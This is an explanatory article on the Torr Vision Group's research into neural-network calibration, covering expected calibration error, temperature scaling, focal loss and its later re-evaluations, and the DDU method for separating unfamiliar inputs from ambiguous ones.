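# Torr Vision Group research on calibration and uncertainty in deep networks

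## What overconfidence is and how to measure it

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it picks. In many classifiers this number is too high. The network is right most of the time, but it gives some of its wrong answers a probability close to 1. The Torr Vision Group, a machine learning and computer vision group at the University of Oxford, has studied why this happens and how to get confidence scores that a person or a machine can act on.

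A network can be overconfident and still be very accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It misread only 1.69% of the test digits, but its average confidence on those was 86%. On random noise, its confidence averaged 91%. Such errors matter when other decisions depend on the network's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and obstructions. When the network is unsure, the car should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. In a hospital, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, would send low-confidence images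 to a physician. Neither safeguard works if the network is 95% confident in its mistakes, because both are triggered by low confidence.

The Torr Vision Group began at Oxford Brookes University in 2005 and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013, according to its website. Its leader, Philip Torr, has also been chief scientific advisor to Five AI, according to the University of Oxford's page *Philip Torr*. Five AI was a British self-driving software company that the German car-parts maker Bosch agreed to buy in April 2022 (AP, *Germany’s Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five*, 2022). *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) proposed a different way to train classifiers, and four of its six researchers listed Five AI as an affiliation. Jishnu Mukhoti and Viveka Kulharia were joint first authors. The group's other well-known result,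 a method for recognising unfamiliar inputs, appeared in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, or DDU (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021). It belongs at least as much to OATML, Yarin Gal's machine learning group in Oxford's computer science department. Mukhoti, a doctoral student of both Torr and Gal, belonged to both groups, while Andreas Kirsch, who shared first authorship with him, was at OATML, as were Joost van Amersfoort and Gal. The Torr Vision Group now works on AI safety, including the safety of generative models and AI agents, and on AI for science.

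### Confidence and calibration

Before it produces any probability, a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. The probabilities are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the confidence is 0.87. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel blame this for many confident errors.

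The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Because the loss stays above zero even when the network classifies an example correctly, training can always lower it further by making the network more confident about that example. Guo and colleagues suspected that this causes much of the overconfidence they found.

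A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, that is, when P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration only makes sense for groups of predictions.

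### Expected calibration error

No test set holds enough predictions at exactly 0.8137 confidence to measure accuracy there. The standard remedy is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. If bin Bₘ holds |Bₘ| of the n predictions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at 0.95 confidence and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.15. It makes the other 40 at 0.65 confidence and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%. Guo and colleagues found values between 4% and 10% on most of the image and text datasets they tested. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, while a much older and less accurate five-layer network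 had an ECE of 4.85%.

A reliability plot shows the same comparison. The horizontal axis is confidence, and the height of each bin's bar is its accuracy. The bars all reach the diagonal when a network is perfectly calibrated, and fall short of it where the network is overconfident. In the example, the bar at 0.65 reaches the diagonal and the bar at 0.95 stops at 0.80. The plot does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few inputs.

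One weakness of ECE is that a trained network makes most of its predictions at high confidence, so when all bins have equal width, the top one or two hold nearly all the predictions and dominate the result. In *MLHNet-Lung* (2026), for example, most of a lung-scan classifier's test scans fell in the bin from 0.80 to 1.00, where average confidence was 0.964 and accuracy was 0.973. These averages are close, but they cannot show whether predictions at 0.99 are more accurate than those at 0.85, and six of the classifier's errors had confidence above 0.70. Because predictions are spread so unevenly across equal-width bins, Mukhoti and colleagues also report adaptive ECE in the focal loss paper. Adaptive ECE sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions, which divides the crowded high-confidence range into many narrow bins.

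ECE also uses only the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a classifier gives a skin photograph 0.60 for a harmless mole and 0.35 for melanoma. If 60% of such photographs show harmless moles, the ECE is perfect whether 5% or 40% of them show melanoma, a difference that would matter to a doctor. Classwise ECE repeats the calculation for the probability of each class and averages the results.

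A perfectly calibrated model can still give confidence scores that don't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a model which ignores its input and always reports how common each class is will be perfectly calibrated. Something close to this happened in a test on children's wrist X-rays, *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026). Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old model, reported a confidence of 90 on 99.4% of the images, and its average confidence was 90.0 for both right and wrong readings. Replacing 90 with the model's true accuracy would bring the ECE close to zero, but the scores still wouldn't help a radiologist decide which X-rays to read again.

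ECE should be read alongside accuracy. Differences in binning also affect comparisons between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularized the simplest repair, temperature scaling, which leaves the trained network unchanged. An engineer runs the network on labelled examples it did not train on (5,000 images in the CIFAR-100 experiments) and records the logits. The engineer then finds the single positive number T, the temperature, that minimizes cross-entropy on those examples when all the logits are divided by T. The system divides the logits of every new input by the same T before applying softmax.

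A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.67. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, at the best temperature, the average loss implied by the model's own probabilities equals its actual average loss. An overconfident model's probabilities imply too small a loss, and raising T closes the gap. The search is easy because there is a single best value as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, the search drives T towards zero and every prediction towards certainty, which is a danger when the held-out set is small.

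Dividing the logits by a positive number does not change their order, so the highest-scoring class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits guarantees this.

Fitting a single temperature reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix of numbers raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49%, because about ten thousand parameters overfit 5,000 images. Medical researchers still use a single temperature. In *DUET-Net* (2026), a classifier of brain tumour scans needed temperatures between 1.28 and 1.48 on three datasets, and its ECE dropped from 0.072 to 0.023 on the dataset where it was worst calibrated.

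The drawback is that the method applies the same temperature to every input, without distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones. When T is above 1, confidence falls on every input, so the prediction at 0.87 drops to 0.67 whether or not it was correct. Confidence is then right on average, but a driver-assistance system that acts only above 0.8 would ignore some obstacles that the network had identified correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues list this among their reasons for changing the training loss instead.

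Overconfidence is also less universal than it seemed in 2017. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that several newer families, such as Vision Transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three more recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Anyone deploying a classifier therefore has to measure whether it is overconfident or underconfident before correcting it. ResNets, which the Oxford group used in much of its work on confidence, belong to the older, overconfident generation.

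### Ambiguous, shifted and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's prediction may deserve low confidence for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. For example, a scrawled digit may look as much like a 4 as a 9, so people would disagree about its label, and collecting more digits would not remove the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data and shrinks when such data is added. A clear picture of a shirt creates this kind of uncertainty for a digit classifier, because nothing in the training data resembles it. The DDU paper illustrates the difference with deliberately ambiguous digits and images of clothing. In practice, a second opinion may help with an ambiguous scan, while a scan unlike any in the training data calls for new training data or a different tool.

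Inputs can also differ from the training data to varying degrees. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. A blurred photograph of a cat is a case of distribution shift, because the image looks different from those in training but "cat" is still the correct class. A photograph of a house number is out-of-distribution (OoD), since none of the ten classes fits. A tester can still compute accuracy and ECE under shift, but neither measure applies to an OoD input because it has no correct class. The best a classifier can do with such an input is signal that something is wrong.

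Researchers judge such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here an OoD input) above a random negative one (here a familiar input). Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose a warning score gives two OoD images 0.9 and 0.4, and two familiar images 0.5 and 0.1. The OoD image scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an OoD image with a familiar one, so the AUROC is 75%.

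AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so it is nearly independent of calibration. The digit reader that was 91% confident in random noise still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually more confident in real digits. A high AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when the cases it looks for are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the digit reader's confidence to detect its mistakes, which made up 1.69% of the test images. The AUROC was 97%, but the share of flagged images that were mistakes averaged only about 48% as the threshold moved from strict to lax.

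## Training a classifier with focal loss

Temperature scaling corrects a network that is already overconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues wanted to prevent overconfidence, so they looked for the point in training where it begins. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 350 epochs, or passes through the training images. They divided the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, by 10 after epochs 150 and 250. They recorded the loss throughout training, separately for images the network classified correctly and incorrectly.

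After epoch 150, the average loss on test images rose, and the ECE rose with it. Misclassified images caused the whole increase in loss, since the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the predicted probabilities spread over the classes, fell for both groups. The network was putting more and more probability on a single class, even when that class was wrong.

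Mukhoti and colleagues trace this to a property of cross-entropy that Guo and colleagues had suspected. Training can keep lowering the loss by raising the network's confidence on images it already gets right. It does this by enlarging the network's weights, which spreads the logits further apart, and the loss would reach zero only if the logits were infinitely far apart. This network reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, but training images kept moving into the highest confidence bin until epoch 350. Larger weights also spread the logits of test images, including those the network gets wrong.

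When the researchers stopped training the cross-entropy network early, keeping the version with the best ECE on held-out images, it was better calibrated on the test set but made significantly more mistakes.

### The loss and why it might work

Their remedy was focal loss. Object-detection researchers had introduced it in 2017 to keep the many easy background regions of a photograph from dominating training. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

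L_f = −(1 − p)^γ log p

where γ is a number that the engineer chooses. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3, an image at p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.0001 instead of 0.105, while an image at p = 0.1 keeps 1.68 of its original 2.30. Nearly all of the loss now comes from images that the network finds hard.

Mukhoti and colleagues explain the effect on confidence partly through entropy. For γ of at least 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp. Multiplying both sides by −log p, which is never negative, gives

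L_f ≥ −log p + γ p log p

An ordinary label q puts all its probability on one class. In that case −log p equals KL(q‖p̂), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction p̂ is from the label. The term −p log p is the correct class's share of the prediction's entropy H[p̂]. Putting the whole entropy in its place can only lower the right-hand side, so

L_f ≥ KL(q‖p̂) − γH[p̂]

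Focal loss is an upper bound on a quantity that falls as predictions match the label more closely and as their entropy rises. Minimizing the loss should therefore discourage very peaked predictions.

The bound is too loose to explain much, though. With γ = 3, the expression −log p + 3p log p is negative whenever p is above 1/3. Focal loss is never negative, so above that value the inequality holds regardless of training. The expression is also lowest at p ≈ 0.63, whereas focal loss on a single labelled image keeps falling until p = 1.

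A more convincing account comes from the gradient, which determines how much each example changes the weights. For a single example, the gradient of focal loss is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

With γ = 3, this factor is 1.29 at p = 0.1, 1.01 at p = 0.25, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. An image with p = 0.9 contributes less than half a percent of the gradient it would contribute under cross-entropy. The loss for that image is still lowest at p = 1, but its gradient barely moves the weights in that direction.

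The weights behaved as this account predicts. The last-layer weights were at first larger in the focal-loss networks than in the cross-entropy network, which fits a factor above 1 early in training. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. The same thing happened in a two-weight model that the researchers trained on artificial data with a tenth of the labels flipped. Both losses led to the same decision boundary, but the cross-entropy model made almost all its mistakes with more than 90% confidence, while the focal-loss model was far less confident in its mistakes.

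### Choosing γ

A larger γ keeps confidence lower. Among fixed values of 1, 2 and 3, Mukhoti and colleagues got the best calibration with 3. But as γ grows, the gradient factor drops at a lower p. With γ = 7 it is below 0.05 at p = 0.5, so learning nearly stops while the network is still undecided, and they warned that training would fail. But in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) successfully trained a ResNet-50 with γ = 7, reaching 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% with cross-entropy.

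Mukhoti and colleagues also proposed a rule that sets γ separately for each example. They wanted the gradient factor g(p, γ) to be above 1 when p, the probability of the correct class, is below about 0.25, and below 1 otherwise. Solving g(p, γ) = 1 gives a γ of about 3 at p = 0.25 and about 5 at p = 0.2. Their rule, FLSD-53 (SD stands for "sample-dependent"), uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. In practice it differs little from a fixed γ of 3. It raises the factor from 1.29 to 1.35 at p = 0.1, and lowers it slightly between roughly 0.13 and 0.2.

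### Results on images and text

The 2020 experiments covered eleven pairings of a dataset and a network. Nine used images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes). The other two used text: 20 Newsgroups, which contains online posts on 20 topics, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative. For each loss, the researchers reported ECE before and after temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on held-out data. The table shows six of the pairings, with ECE in percent.

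| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | FLSD-53 | FLSD-53, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 3.42 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 | 4.27 | 3.73 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.41 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 | 5.48 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.92 | 2.39 | 6.92 | 2.19 |
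| SST, Tree-LSTM | 7.37 | 2.62 | 9.19 | 1.83 |

Before temperature scaling, FLSD-53 had the lower ECE in ten of the eleven pairings, usually by a wide margin. After scaling, it had the lower ECE in all eleven, but the margin ranged from 3.72 points on Tiny-ImageNet to 0.02 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, and was 0.31 points or less in five pairings. Fitting a single temperature achieves most of what focal loss achieves on CIFAR-10.

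Focal loss barely changed accuracy on images. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the error rate was 23.3% for cross-entropy and 23.2% for FLSD-53. On the 20 Newsgroups text dataset, however, it rose from 26.7% to 28.0%. Focal loss reduced the main drawback of temperature scaling, which is that it lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The focal-loss networks for images needed temperatures between 0.9 and 1.2, so scaling hardly changed their confidence. On CIFAR-10, the two focal-loss ResNets were less confident than their cross-entropy counterparts before scaling and more confident after it.

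SST is the exception before scaling because focal loss made the network underconfident, as the best temperature for FLSD-53, 0.7, shows. A fixed γ of 3 did even worse than FLSD-53, with an ECE of 16.05%, while γ = 2 gave 3.05% and needed no scaling. A γ that suits image networks can evidently be too high for another task.

### Noisy and unfamiliar inputs

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested how well the softmax entropy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 images from out-of-distribution photographs of house numbers. With ResNet-110, cross-entropy gave an AUROC of 61.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. FLSD-53 gave 90.8%, and focal loss with a fixed γ of 3 gave 96.7%. With a Wide-ResNet, cross-entropy already reached 96.8% and FLSD-53 added only 1.5 points, so the large gain with ResNet-110 is due in large part to an unusually poor baseline.

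They ran the same test for distribution shift, using CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy noise. FLSD-53 had the highest AUROC with both networks, at 85.1% and 87.1%. Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, beat focal loss with a fixed γ of 3 (84.1% against 82.3%, and 85.0% against 82.2%). Brier loss also beat FLSD-53 on house numbers with ResNet-110.

In a summary on the group's website, Mukhoti and colleagues say that focal loss can be better than temperature scaling, especially on out-of-distribution samples. Their results support this for the two networks they tested, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the architecture. The group's later method, DDU, uses feature density, which is a stronger signal of unfamiliar inputs than softmax entropy.

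### An optimum in the wrong place

A proper loss has its lowest expected value when the model reports the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is proper, but focal loss is not. Suppose that a certain kind of blurry photograph shows a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10% of the time, and the network cannot tell which. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, while focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 0.65.

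Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each training image normally has one definite label, and for a single such image focal loss is still lowest when the network gives that label probability 1. This answers the objection only for images the network can fit individually, because when it has to treat similar images alike, its predictions depend on the average loss across them.

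Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, prove that the probabilities that minimize focal loss match the true ones only if γ is 0 or all the possible classes are equally likely. Otherwise focal loss lowers the highest probabilities and raises middling ones. It keeps the classes in the same order, so the top answer is still the right one to give. But when there are many classes and some are very unlikely, it can make the very unlikely ones seem even less likely. This is a reason for caution in medicine, where a doctor may care about a dangerous disease even when it is an unlikely diagnosis.

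Komisarenko and Kull explain why focal loss improves calibration even though it is improper. They prove that training with focal loss is equivalent to training with a proper loss while a fixed extra layer raises the network's confidence. In the cat example, that layer would turn 0.65 into 0.90. The finished network has no such layer, so its confidence stays at 0.65 and it is underconfident on its training data. Networks are less accurate on new data, which normally makes them overconfident, and the two errors offset each other. In the researchers' rough calculation, the missing layer is similar to temperature scaling with T between 0.4 and 0.5 for the usual values of γ, while cross-entropy networks typically need a T between 2 and 2.5 on new data. The product is about 1, which means no correction.

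This fits the evidence well, including the failures. The two errors may differ in size, and in Komisarenko and Kull's own runs with γ = 3, the best temperature was 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 on CIFAR-10, where the network was clearly underconfident. Proper losses can also improve calibration, as Brier loss did in the 2020 experiments, where it cut the ECE of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 17.52% to 6.52% before scaling.

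### Does the gain survive temperature scaling?

If focal loss only lowered confidence, temperature scaling could do the same without retraining. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang argued that focal loss can do harm because it makes a network harder to correct afterwards. They trained 32-layer ResNets on images and a small convolutional network on text, five times for each loss. On all four datasets, focal loss gave far better calibration than cross-entropy before temperature scaling but worse calibration after it.

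They argue that holding confidence down discards information. They estimated how hard each training image was from the epoch at which the network began to classify it correctly every time. Under cross-entropy, the highest logits varied widely and tended to be larger for easy images than for hard ones. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, brought the highest logits of easy and hard images closer together, and focal loss did so to a lesser degree. Temperature scaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it cannot separate easy images from hard ones again.

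Other researchers have since repeated the comparison with larger networks. Komisarenko and Kull trained each ResNet-50 five times, and Lin, Tao and colleagues trained theirs three times in *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025). The next table shows ECE in percent after temperature scaling, with cross-entropy first and focal loss second. The focal loss is FLSD-53 except in the row for Wang and colleagues, who used a fixed γ of 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100.

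| Researchers and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 1.35 / 0.95 | 3.42 / 2.00 | 5.48 / 1.76 |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-32 | 0.95 / 1.39 | 1.35 / 2.14 | not tested |
| Komisarenko and Kull, ResNet-50 | 1.03 / 1.30 | 3.01 / 1.89 | 5.57 / 2.06 |
| Lin and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 1.32 / 1.15 | 3.05 / 2.57 | 5.16 / 2.18 |

On CIFAR-10 the differences are a fraction of a point, and neither loss is consistently better. On Tiny-ImageNet focal loss leaves less than half the error in every test. The disagreement on CIFAR-100 probably has to do with γ. Wang and colleagues chose the value with the lowest ECE before scaling, regardless of accuracy, and their focal-loss network had an accuracy of 60.4%, against 64.6% for cross-entropy. On 20 Newsgroups accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.2%. Their results show that setting γ too high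 to get a low ECE reduces accuracy, but they don't show that a moderate γ harms a larger network.

Wang and colleagues also tried an inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ log p, which gives extra weight to easy examples and makes overconfidence worse. After temperature scaling, it still beat cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets, but not on the other two. With a different correction method, the advantage on CIFAR-10 also disappeared.

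### Newer losses and newer networks

Several later losses keep the basic idea of focal loss but change the weighting. Dual focal loss also uses the probability of the strongest competing class, to counter underconfidence. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, describe adaptive focal loss as adjusting the penalty to how miscalibrated a prediction is. Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce the ECE published for adaptive focal loss, even after corresponding with its developers.

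Lin and colleagues found that focal loss, which is meant to concentrate training on the hardest examples, doesn't do so for the very hardest ones. For γ = 3, the gradient factor peaks near p = 0.1 and falls back to 1 as p approaches 0, so the worst mistakes get no more weight than under cross-entropy. Their loss, BSCE-GRA, multiplies the gradient directly by a score based on the probabilities of all classes. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it had an ECE of 1.59% without post-hoc scaling, compared with 5.53% for FLSD-53.

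Changing the network matters more than these refinements. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, tested FLSD-53 on two pretrained vision transformers with Tiny-ImageNet. With Swin-Tiny, the ECE before temperature scaling was 1.62% for cross-entropy and 7.69% for focal loss. With ViT-Small, focal loss had a slightly lower ECE (4.14% against 4.65%), but its accuracy was 1.5 points lower. Zhou and colleagues describe focal-loss predictions as overconfident, yet the temperatures they fitted to them were all between 0.7 and 0.9, which indicates underconfidence. Their cross-entropy networks needed temperatures of only 1.0 to 1.4, so there was little overconfidence for focal loss to offset. Focal loss would presumably do worse on networks such as ConvNeXt, which are underconfident even without it.

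Temperature scaling also narrows the differences between training methods. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, compared training with cross-entropy to seven alternatives, including focal loss. On the CIFAR datasets, the methods' ECE ranged from 2.2% to 6.3% before scaling and from 0.5% to 1.1% after it. They also measured cross-entropy on the test data, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. After scaling, focal loss gave a lower test cross-entropy than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets and 20 Newsgroups, but a higher one on Tiny-ImageNet and all three tabular datasets, such as Covertype (0.293 against 0.248). Their Tiny-ImageNet networks had a much lower test loss than those of Komisarenko and Kull, so focal loss may help on that dataset only with weaker networks.

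### When to choose focal loss

For an already trained network, cross-entropy plus temperature scaling is the sensible choice because it needs only a few thousand labelled examples and doesn't change accuracy. It is also a better starting point than focal loss for pretrained transformers and tabular data.

Focal loss is worth trying when a convolutional network trained from scratch on a task with many classes still has a sizeable ECE after cross-entropy training and temperature scaling. It can also help when there is too little spare data to fit a temperature reliably, although checking the result still requires some labelled examples. A γ of 3 is a reasonable first value, and a drop in accuracy is a sign that it is too high. When held-out data is available, it makes sense to fit a temperature after training with focal loss as well. On the film reviews, temperature scaling reduced the ECE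 of the network trained with γ = 3 from 16.05% to 1.78%.

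## Telling unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones

Temperature scaling and focal loss both adjust a network's probabilities. Those probabilities can show that an input is ambiguous, but they don't reliably show whether it resembles anything in the training data. DDU also measures feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs.

A one-dimensional case shows why a single number is not enough. Suppose every input is a point on a line and belongs to one of two equally common classes, which are normally distributed with variance 1 and centred at −2 and 2. At position x, the log odds in favour of the right-hand class are 4x, so even a perfect classifier becomes more certain the farther a point lies from 0. The density measures how common points are at each position.

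| Position | Probability of right-hand class | Density | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.054 | ambiguous |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | clear |
| 8 | almost exactly 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | unfamiliar |

Points at 0 are fairly common and split evenly between the two classes. Points at 8 are about 18 million times rarer, yet the softmax entropy there is practically zero, as it is at 2. Someone relying only on entropy would therefore trust a prediction at 8 more than one at 0.

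### Why softmax entropy is unreliable

A trained network's certainty about unfamiliar inputs may vary, because training constrains its predictions only where there is data. Elsewhere, they depend on chance factors such as the random starting weights. In the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on one-dimensional data with two labels and no examples between −2 and 2. In that gap, the networks disagreed, and their softmax entropies ranged from low to high. The entropy was reliably high around −4 and 4, where the training labels were ambiguous.

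A deep ensemble makes use of this disagreement. It consists of several networks trained separately, whose predictions the user averages. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + mutual information

The mutual information is high when the networks disagree. Suppose two networks both give an ambiguous digit 50/50. The average is also 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is 0.69 too, so the mutual information is zero. For a picture of a shirt, one network gives 99/1 and the other 1/99. The average is again 50/50, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06, so the mutual information is 0.64. A user with only one of these networks would mistake the shirt for a clear digit.

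Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two inputs have the same total entropy and the ensemble disagrees more about one of them, at least some of its networks must have lower softmax entropy on that input than on the other. The proof does not establish how many networks do, and softmax entropy often detects unfamiliar inputs tolerably well on standard test sets. The researchers attribute this to the fact that few familiar images in those sets are ambiguous, so high entropy usually indicates an unfamiliar image.

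### The DDU procedure

An ensemble of five networks costs five times as much to train and run as a single network. DDU needs only one network and one pass per input:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation, using ordinary cross-entropy. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input.
2. Run the training set through the network once and record the features, which are the outputs of the last convolutional layer. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of its features, and its share π_c of the training examples.
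3. For a new input with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the density is below a threshold, treat the input as unfamiliar and disregard the prediction.
4. If the density is high, read the softmax entropy. High entropy means that the input is ambiguous, and low entropy means that it is clear.

The engineer sets the threshold so that about 99% of training inputs pass, which requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling still works as usual because it changes the softmax probabilities but not the density.

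The Gaussians give a probability for each class, so they could also classify the input, but less well than softmax. On CIFAR-10, they were almost as accurate (95.88% against 95.97%), but their ECE before temperature scaling was 4.12%, compared with 2.23% for softmax. Mukhoti and colleagues show that a model with one Gaussian per class generally cannot be the best at both classification, which requires getting the relative odds of the classes right, and density estimation, which requires fitting how common the features are overall. In the one-dimensional example, one model can be best at both only because the classes really are Gaussian. DDU therefore keeps the softmax layer for classification and uses the Gaussians only for density.

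### Feature collapse and spectral normalisation

Feature density can identify unfamiliar inputs only if their features are unusual. Training does not require a classifier to preserve information that doesn't help separate its classes, so it may give a shirt the same features as a digit. This is called feature collapse, and no density estimate over those features can tell the two inputs apart.

The intended protection is a two-sided limit on distances, known as a bi-Lipschitz condition. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, and a feature extractor f,

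K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

where d is distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. The upper limit stops small changes in an input from causing large changes in its features.

Spectral normalisation caps the factor by which a layer can stretch distances. Suppose a residual block outputs x + g(x), and g stretches distances by a factor of at most c. The distance between two outputs is then between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times the distance between the inputs. With c = 0.5, for example, the block cannot shrink any distance by more than half.

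The lower limit follows only if c, the cap on each layer, is below 1. Mukhoti and colleagues set it to 3 after cross-validation in one of their main experiments, so their networks have no such guarantee. The method encourages the condition but doesn't enforce it. They also changed the shortcuts where a ResNet shrinks the image. A standard shortcut there reads only one pixel in every four, so they average all four instead.

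Two earlier single-pass methods, DUQ and SNGP, are also designed to preserve distances, but they replace the softmax layer. DUQ, whose lead developer Joost van Amersfoort also worked on DDU, measures how far an input's features are from the centre of each class. An ambiguous input lies between two centres and can seem far from both, so DUQ may misclassify it as unfamiliar. SNGP combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It gives one overall uncertainty estimate instead of separate estimates for unfamiliarity and ambiguity.

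### Results of the DDU experiments

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the separation directly on Dirty-MNIST, a dataset they built from equal numbers of ordinary MNIST digits and artificial digits that blend two real ones. They trained three networks on it and tried to distinguish its test images from pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy gave an AUROC of 83% to 84% with all three, because many blended digits had entropies as high as those of the clothes. Feature density gave 99.9% with a spectrally normalised ResNet-18, but only 89.0% with VGG-16 and 71.4% with LeNet, which both lack residual connections.

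The researchers next tested DDU on active learning, in which an engineer repeatedly labels the examples a model is most uncertain about and retrains the model. Starting from 20 labelled MNIST digits and adding five at a time, DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, compared with 245 for softmax entropy and 155 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. DDU's lead over softmax entropy grew when the researchers mixed 1,000 ordinary digits with 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits and never got much beyond 50%.

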